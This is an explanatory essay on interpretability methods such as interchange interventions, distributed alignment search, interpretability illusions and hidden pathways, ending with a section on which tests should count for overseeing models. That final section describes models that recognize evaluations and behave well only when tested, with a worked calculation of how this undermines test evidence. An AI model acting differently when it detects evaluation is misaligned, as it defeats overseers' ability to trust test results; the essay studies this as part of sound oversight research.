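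If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and step 4 is an ordinary comparison of outputs. With four possible inputs, output agreement covers 4 of the 16 base-source pairs, and IIA covers all 16.

### XOR by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(2 - a - b)$$

Its output is the smaller of the two, which it can compute as $u - \text{ReLU}(u - v)$. A positive output counts as true.

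| Input | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. One explanation has two variables, "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and returns true when both are true. Its map assigns the first variable to $u$ and the second to $v$, where any positive activation means true.

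Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and we swap the first variable. In the algorithm, "at least one input is 1" becomes true while "not both" stays true, so the output changes to true. In the network, $u$ rises from 0 to 2 while $v$ stays at 2, so the output rises to 2, which also counts as true. XOR is false for both the base and the source, so the swap produces an output that neither gives by itself, and the network's output still matches the explanation's. The outputs also match for the other 15 pairs, and for all 16 pairs when we swap the second variable, so the IIA is 1 for both variables.

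A rival explanation uses the statements "both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1", and returns true when both are false. It maps $u = 2$ to the first statement being true and $v = 2$ to the second being true. It gives the right output for all four inputs and fits every activation in the table. But suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we swap the variable in $u$. The algorithm's output stays false because "both inputs are 1" is false for either input, while in the network $u$ rises from 0 to 1 and the output becomes true. The two outputs match for only 6 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.375.

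The rival fails because of the map we chose. If we instead take $u = 0$ to mean "neither" and $v = 0$ to mean "both", the rival passes every swap, because it is then the first explanation with each statement negated. A third algorithm, "$a$ but not $b$, or $b$ but not $a$", fails wherever we place its variables in this layer, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations and so the layer doesn't encode which input was 1.

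### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger and co-authors recount earlier work on a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in being "same" or "different". The researchers found no group of neurons that matched the intermediate variable "these two are the same". They did find a match after rotating the layer, which means describing the same activations along new axes. Distributed alignment search trains such a rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. If the columns of $R$ are the perpendicular unit directions assigned to the variable, the swap changes the base activation $h_b$ to

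$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Only the part along those directions comes from the source activation $h_s$.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had already added the first two numbers scored better than the same hypothesis for either other pair, but no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate.

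The least informative algorithm scored perfectly in every layer. Its only variable was the total, so swapping that variable only makes the model give the source input's answer. The algorithm doesn't specify the order of the additions. We therefore learn little from an IIA of 1 until we know how much structure the algorithm has. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a hypothesis claims and how accurate it is. They address it by assigning different algorithms to different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained.

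### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can get a perfect score. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every circuit, and they searched in two directions.

Starting from circuits, they ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and tried every assignment of neurons to the intermediate gates. They found 159 maps with an IIA of 1, not counting maps contained in larger ones. Both candidates had such maps, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

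The total of 45,500 readings deserves less weight than the other total, because those readings only had to be consistent with the network's ordinary computation, which is a weaker requirement than remaining correct under swaps. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit. Some treat a first-layer neuron as NAND ("not both") by cutting its range at −0.003, and others treat it as NOR ("neither") by cutting at 0.321. The same ambiguity arose for $u$ in the hand-built network, where swaps resolved it. Other readings use identical cut-offs and differ only in what a later neuron would do if one earlier neuron indicated that both inputs were 1 while another indicated that both were 0, which a swap can cause but no input can.

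Swaps also ruled out most algorithms, but they didn't narrow the choice to one. Of 56 formulas for XOR that could fit in the second network, four had a perfect map. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect map. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers of readings and perfect maps, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

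Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, but researchers have found several circuits for one behavior in language models too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, yet connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words showed that the model represented both in the same way. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

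Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search procedure chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. Some of the differences among the 85 XOR circuits are probably harmless too, since adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits from several defensible analyses were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular neuron groups in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

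### The unrestricted-map theorem

The maps in the XOR search assigned whole neurons to variables, and distributed alignment search allows rotations. Causal abstraction itself doesn't require either limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a map may transform each layer's activations in any reversible way, then every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

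1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
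5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that overwrite a variable with a value some input could have given it, as interchange interventions do.

The proof builds a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation. The map first gives each layer new coordinates, each of which encodes the layer's entire activation. This is possible because a countable set of inputs produces only countably many activations, while a real number can take uncountably many values. By the second condition, the code identifies everything about the input that the algorithm's variables depend on, so each variable's value can be read from its coordinate.

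After a swap, one coordinate holds the source's code and the rest hold the base's. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's output for that base and source. The third condition ensures that such an activation exists. For XOR with one swapped variable, the map would contain an entry for each of the 12 pairs with different inputs, and the network would only turn the chosen activation into "true" or "false". This map has the same flaw as the lookup-table decomposition of weights, since someone could build either without studying the network's computation.

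The hand-built XOR network shows why the second condition matters. For the base (0, 0), the algorithm "$a$ but not $b$, or $b$ but not $a$" outputs 0 when we swap in the value of "$a$ but not $b$" from (0, 1), and 1 when we swap it in from (1, 0). The network has identical hidden activations for those two sources, so even an unrestricted map can't make its outputs differ. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely meet the condition before training, and they observed no collisions in the small networks they studied.

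### Aligning models that can't do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so the team tested this by training maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had matched the algorithm well in early layers and poorly in the third, which seemed to show where the network carried out the algorithm. With flexible non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Networks with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80 percent.

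They then tested language models on naming the recipient of a gift. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something away, the model should name Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. A model with random weights can't name the right person on its own, so the map must have supplied the right answers after the swaps.

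The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly perfectly both before and after that point, so its score didn't show whether the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's ability.

Even flexible maps failed for an algorithm that only copies the first object into a variable. Every kind of map stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

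### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps. In the language models, linear maps separated trained from untrained networks, but non-linear maps didn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only the improvement over that baseline.

But a restriction needs a justification, and Sutter, Minder and their co-authors could not find a principled one. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. However, Geiger and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

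Linear maps can also pass by accident. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose "the man" has coordinates (−3, −1) on these two directions and "the woman" has (3, −1), where a negative second number means a singular verb. If we replace the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with that of "the woman", both coordinates rise by 3, giving (0, 2), and the model continues "the man" with "are". The swap makes gender seem to determine the verb's number, which is false of English and of the model. The researchers found such features with trained linear maps in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

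The 159 perfect maps for XOR already met this restriction, since they assigned neurons to gates without any rotation or non-linear transformation. Restricting the map keeps the test from becoming trivial, but it doesn't narrow the explanations to one.

### Trying the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, with an entry for every combination it will be applied to. One safeguard is to train the map on some inputs and test it on others. When Sutter, Minder and their co-authors trained their map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. But the same kind of map had scored almost perfectly on new sentences with names seen in training, even in models with random weights. So the safeguard depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs, as off-distribution tests of output agreement do.

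Geiger and co-authors base their answer to the theorem on this requirement. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. Explanations usually have to cover unobserved cases. If a child sorts pairs of shapes and faces by whether they match, and we attribute this to a general concept of "same", we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An artificial map gives no reason to expect this, because we can't use it to predict how the system will treat an arrow. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's answers to altered questions, such as whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

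This requirement can't reduce the number of explanations for XOR. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little random noise, and every perfect map already works on all of them. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks trained on several gates, which suggests that broader tasks might help, but those networks typically still had more than one.

### Accepting every explanation that gives control

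Having several explanations might be acceptable. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and consider a pragmatic standard under which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Geiger and co-authors add that an aligned map always gives a kind of control, because it specifies what to overwrite to set each variable.

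All 159 XOR maps meet this standard for the swaps they describe, but not for every change a developer might make. Suppose one map places "at least one input is 1" in a certain neuron, and the developer deletes that neuron to remove this step. If any of the 85 perfect circuits leaves the neuron out, the network contains a way to compute XOR without it. The *Dead Salmons* paper calls this overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behavior, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

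The control can also be worthless. With the map from the proof, setting a variable gives the right output only because the map looks up that output and finds an activation that produces it. Anyone who can overwrite activations could force the same output without the algorithm.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work the same way without choosing an algorithm to describe them. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior. They then check how often two variants of the same network have more similar activations than one variant from each network. If the networks work the same way, this should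 happen about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if it happens half the time and 0 if it always happens.

They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. All the networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so comparing their outputs would barely have distinguished them. On the task with two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

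The method depends on knowing which parts of a network are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits for the two-name task to identify those parts. The XOR network has 85 perfect circuits, each with different parts outside it, so the choice of circuit would determine which variants count as the same method. Researchers could instead build a network by hand for each of the four surviving formulas and rank the formulas by how similar each network's activations are to the trained network's. But a close match would still depend on which of many possible networks they built for each formula.

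## Interventions that succeed through the wrong pathway

An interchange intervention combines activations from two inputs, which may create a state that no real input produces. This happened in the hand-built XOR network, whose two hidden units add up to 2 for every real input but both equaled 2 after one of the swaps. The swap was still informative because nothing else in that small network could respond to the unusual state. In a larger network, such a state can activate parts that are inactive on real inputs, and those parts may produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

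### An answer from a dormant direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion and showed how it can arise from two unrelated directions in one layer. Two activations are enough to illustrate the idea.

Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are", and one of its layers has activations $(x, y)$ equal to (2, 0) for plural subjects and (−2, 0) for singular ones. Later parts of the network use $y$ but not $x$, and $y$ is 0 on every real input. The choice of verb therefore depends on another pathway, which contributes $s = 1$ for plural subjects and $s = -1$ for singular ones. The model answers "are" if $s + y$ is positive and "is" if it is negative.

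The layer therefore plays no part in the choice. Now an experimenter runs a singular sentence and copies in activations from a plural one:

| What the experimenter copies | Resulting $(x, y)$ | $s + y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −1 | is |
| $x$ only | (2, 0) | −1 | is |
| $y$ only | (−2, 0) | −1 | is |
| Both | (2, 0) | −1 | is |
| The component along the diagonal | (0, 2) | 1 | are |

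The last row uses the swap from distributed alignment search, with the single direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v = (-2, 0) + 2\sqrt{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 2)$$

The diagonal differs between the two sentences only because of $x$, and it affects the answer only because of $y$. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $x$ causally disconnected and a direction like $y$ dormant. Someone who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the model gets information from this layer about whether the subject is plural. Distributed alignment search could easily settle on the diagonal, because it looks for a direction that changes the answer.

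Along the opposite diagonal, the same copy gives (0, −2) and lowers the sum to −3, so one could also say that the layer stores plurality twice, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would then have to contain such a canceling pair.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming a gift's recipient. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream to carry the order of the two names. The figures below come from the conference version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024). A reduction above 100 percent means that the model's preference for the original name reversed on average.

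| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the original name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the next weights can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later weights can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

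In the MLP layer, swapping one direction had more effect than swapping the whole activation, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal.

The argument also applies to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 change in the weights. A rank-1 edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction, even in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

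### Whether a sound explanation can be an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the test behind the third and fifth rows. That test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore, and treats a large loss of effect as the sign of an illusion. They applied it to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number $x$ to its output:

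$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The number travels through $h_3$, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. Replacing the value along this direction for an input of 1 with the value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this part raises the output only to 1.8. This is 20 percent of the original change, so the correct direction counts as an illusion.

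By the same formula, the diagonal through $h_1$ and the dormant $h_2$ keeps 40 percent of its effect, so the test makes it look sounder than the correct direction. The scores also depend on scaling. If the readable part is rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note the original code does, both directions keep their full effect, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to make the correct direction look even worse. A real MLP layer has many outputs, so the test may distinguish directions better there, but a loss of effect is not enough to identify an illusion.

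Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from language models weak. GPT-2 solves the task about 92 percent of the time, so they regard a swap that changes only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. The reduction in preference can also mislead. If a swap lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the preference without changing any answers. In the experiments on facts, the researchers had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which encourages overfitting. The conference version, which Atticus Geiger co-wrote after working on the reply, acknowledges that the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

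Both sides accept the geometry. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information, and see no reason why a sound direction should avoid the part of the space that later weights ignore. This is a good objection to one way of detecting illusions, but it does not settle whether a particular swap used the model's normal computation, which depends on what happens in the later layers.

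### How common unnatural states are

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose one class of inputs produces activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the circle, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. They prove that swapping coordinates between enough pairs must produce such points, unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

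They also tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. So these methods routinely produce unnatural states, but that doesn't make their results wrong.

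An unnatural state is often harmless. In the sketch with "is" and "are", setting $x$ to 50 would be very unnatural but would change nothing. If later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing its size but not its sign has no effect.

Other unnatural states activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for all four. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

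- The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit rises to 0.5, and it alone makes the network answer A.
- The state (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The silent unit stays at 0, and a unit that also responds to real class A inputs produces the answer.

The same edit succeeds both times, but only once through a unit that the network normally uses.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. In an extended version of this network, real inputs lead to a third class only if a separate context signal exceeds 1.25. After the first edit, the threshold drops to 0.75. Tests with a weak context signal would miss the change.

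The edit supports the claim that adding a vector can turn B into A, but not the claim that the model normally distinguishes the classes this way. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing the distance between an altered activation and the average of real activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. But they warn that a small distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they had no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

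### Pathways planted in language models

Nobody knows all the pathways of a real language model, so nobody can usually check which one an intervention used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted their own in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot h - b)$$

where $h$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot h$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is silent on all of those prompts, so the model's decisions stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot h$ past $b$ activates the unit, which can then change the answer. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and ran the model again. If a successful intervention now failed, it had produced the right answer by the wrong mechanism.

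The experiments used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she", and four kinds of pathway. Three kinds push neurons outside their normal range, using either new units that are normally silent, one existing neuron, or 64 existing neurons. The fourth spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural.

Their detection method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), limits every later neuron to the range it has on real prompts that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

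$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\text{margin after the intervention} - \text{margin with later neurons limited}}{\text{typical margin on real prompts}}$$

The margin is how strongly the model favors its answer over the alternative. Negative results count as zero. If an intervention produces a margin of 3, the limits reduce it to 0.5, and the typical margin is 4, then HPC is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism than to a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows the range across models and tasks.

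| Detector | Pathways that push neurons out of range | Pathways that keep neurons in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after moving activations toward natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the genuine pathway often needs a larger change.

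The AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 is a best case, because limiting a new unit to its normal value of zero switches it off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. Pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range are a fairer test, and no version of HPC detected them reliably for every model and task.

### Optimizers prefer the shortcut

The pathways strongly affected distributed alignment search. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the "he" or "she" task got more than half of their margin from those pathways. For "is" or "are", the share was 0.2 to 7 percent in GPT-2 and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. When they barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal for "he" or "she", it still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, mostly through planted pathways. An optimizer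 rewarded for changing the answer will use the easiest route, much as the adversarial search over weight components found damaging combinations that random masks had missed.

These percentages don't estimate how often published results are wrong, because Liu and Chen made their pathways powerful. An intervention that exceeded a unit's threshold by one standard deviation shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 20.

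Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On "he" or "she", the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate also fell, from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when the search could not use the genuine signal, at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

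Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways in the unmodified models. When they limited the later neurons, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical margin. In Pythia-6.9B, they kept the search from using the main direction of variation and the direction it had found before. The search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes showed the warning sign. This supports Wu and colleagues, since the genuine signal apparently extended beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen, however, about 30 percent of the successes from a similar restricted search on "is" or "are" showed the warning sign.

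The search for natural hidden pathways would have missed nearly all wrong-mechanism successes in which neurons stayed within their normal range, so a clean result has limited value. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed within it.

### Parasite features

A misleading route can also run through a direction the model uses all the time. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a link between a direction that separates inputs and a direction that steers outputs, where the model doesn't use one to control the other. They treat the illusion involving disconnected and dormant directions as a special case of this.

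With a linear map, a swap can read along one direction, $d$, and write along another, $w$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(d \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

A rotation forces the direction $d$ that reads a feature to be the same as the direction $w$ that writes it, but other maps let them differ. In the earlier example, "the man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is the verb's number. If the map reads gender with $d = (1, 0)$ and writes it with $w = (1, 0.5)$, giving "the man" the gender value of "the woman" moves it to (3, 2), and the model continues with "are". Swapping in the value of another masculine subject, at −2.8, moves the second coordinate by only 0.1, so the verb stays singular. The false rule that women take plural verbs therefore passes every such test. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists whenever the groups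 are far enough apart, and compact enough, relative to the change needed to steer the output.

Unlike that rule, the hypothesis in the second case is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether the ones digits carry and use this to set the tens digit. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

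Three checks suggest that the map had found a parasite:

- Removing the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.
- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy. Carrying never adds 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence.
- When the researchers moved activations around the plane of the two directions, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. In a genuine case, agreement between subject and verb, the two could line up.

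Other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, so the small drop in accuracy is not decisive. The model may also represent the carry in some form the map can't find. Sutter and colleagues offer no training method that prevents parasites. They recommend using flexible maps where simple ones fail, and then checking the resulting pathway as they did here. Limiting later neurons to their normal range would probably not expose a parasite, because the altered state can resemble one the model reaches from other inputs.

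### Circuit scores in a distorted context

Circuit scores raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Replacing every signal from outside a circuit can give its parts inputs they never receive in the full model, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. They compared replacing signals with values from another prompt (resampling), with averages and with zeros.

Two circuits of equal size are misranked if the one with the better KL-based score matches the full model's answer on fewer of 100 new prompts. The misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent reported earlier came from resampling. Mean and zero ablation misranked more pairs on the same four tasks in pretrained language models.

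| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Most of the errors under resampling were small. The preferred circuit reproduced, on average, only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer answers than the other one. The researchers ran each new prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of these errors may be due to chance.

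The losses could be much larger with zero ablation. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping parts of published ones. For a circuit that completes a range of years, zero ablation misranked 53.4 percent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, compared with 4.4 percent and 1.2 points for resampling.

To test whether the context was responsible, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error was at least half a point and persisted on new prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some combination made the score favor the better circuit on new prompts too. This included 49 of the 50 pairs originally scored with resampling. Even signals from real prompts, as in resampling, can therefore distort the context, just as two natural points in a circle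 can combine into an unnatural one.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores best. It doesn't provide a better score, because the researchers already knew which circuit should score best and searched for combinations that favored it. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit can't compute by itself.

Geng and colleagues' yardstick is the answers on new prompts, measured with resampling, so the supposedly better circuit is only better under resampling. This may also make mean and zero ablation look worse than they are, because only resampling uses the same kind of replacement for the score and the yardstick.

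The misranking rates don't show how often the score favors the wrong mechanism either. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models with known mechanisms. In nine of them, circuits found by EAP-IG reproduced more of the model's answers on average than the known mechanism did, and in the tenth the two tied.

### What must accompany a successful intervention

A successful intervention shows that changing an activation can change the model's answer. Further evidence is needed to show that the model normally uses that activation in the stated way, and each available check can miss some kinds of error.

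| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the intervention on new inputs and many pairs | A direction fitted to a few examples | A wrong route that works on all of them |
| Remove the part during normal runs | A part the model doesn't need | A part it does use, if others compensate |
| Limit later neurons to their normal range | Dependence on neurons outside that range | Unnatural combinations within it, and parasite features |
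| Use the same method to support a false claim | A method that can confirm almost anything | Errors specific to the real claim |
| Repeat a circuit score with other replacement signals | A ranking that depends on the replacement | A distortion common to all of them |

These checks are more convincing when they draw on different kinds of evidence. For example, Makelov and colleagues trained a residual-stream direction for name order in GPT-2 to change the model's answers, so its success alone could have been another shortcut. But earlier work had identified the attention heads that read this information. The researchers used those heads to calculate another direction without training it on the answers, and swapping along it changed 45.1 percent of answers. Swapping along the MLP direction, which they had trained to change answers, changed only 4.2 percent.

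## Which tests should count for oversight

Oversight here means the decisions that developers, outside evaluators and regulators make about whether to trust, restrict or change a model. An explanation with errors can still support such a decision if the decision doesn't depend on those errors. People disagree about which test an explanation should have to pass. Some would judge it by its predictions on new inputs, some by whether it recovers the model's mechanism, and the strictest would require it to account for the actual weights.

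### The prediction standard

The case for judging explanations by their predictions has three premises:

1. Oversight decisions depend on what the model will do.
2. An explanation can improve a decision only by improving predictions of what the model will do.
3. The best evidence that its predictions will be right is success on inputs that played no part in building it.

Agreement in behavior is easy to test because testers only need to run the model. They can also score an explanation in the same way whether it is a sentence, a decision tree or a circuit.

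The third premise fails if the model can tell a test from real use. "The model refuses to help with fraud" and "the model refuses to help with fraud when the request looks like a test" predict the same answers on every test the model recognizes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness of evaluation among three main limits of testing only the finished model. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed how such awareness affects models' behavior.

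A simple case shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose evaluators see a 10 percent chance that a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize a test, and the model passes 100 tests. If it recognizes all of them, the passes are no evidence and the chance stays at 10 percent. If it recognizes each one with probability 0.99, independently, a bad model would pass all 100 with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance that this one is bad falls to

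$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.37}{0.1 \times 0.37 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

If a bad model recognizes each test independently with probability 0.9, it would pass all 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts. Assuming independence is optimistic, because tests from one team tend to share telltale features, and a model that has learned those features may recognize the whole set.

Defenders of the prediction standard can reply that testers should use more realistic inputs. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model before release, and this improved the company's risk estimates and made the model less likely to recognize that it was being evaluated.

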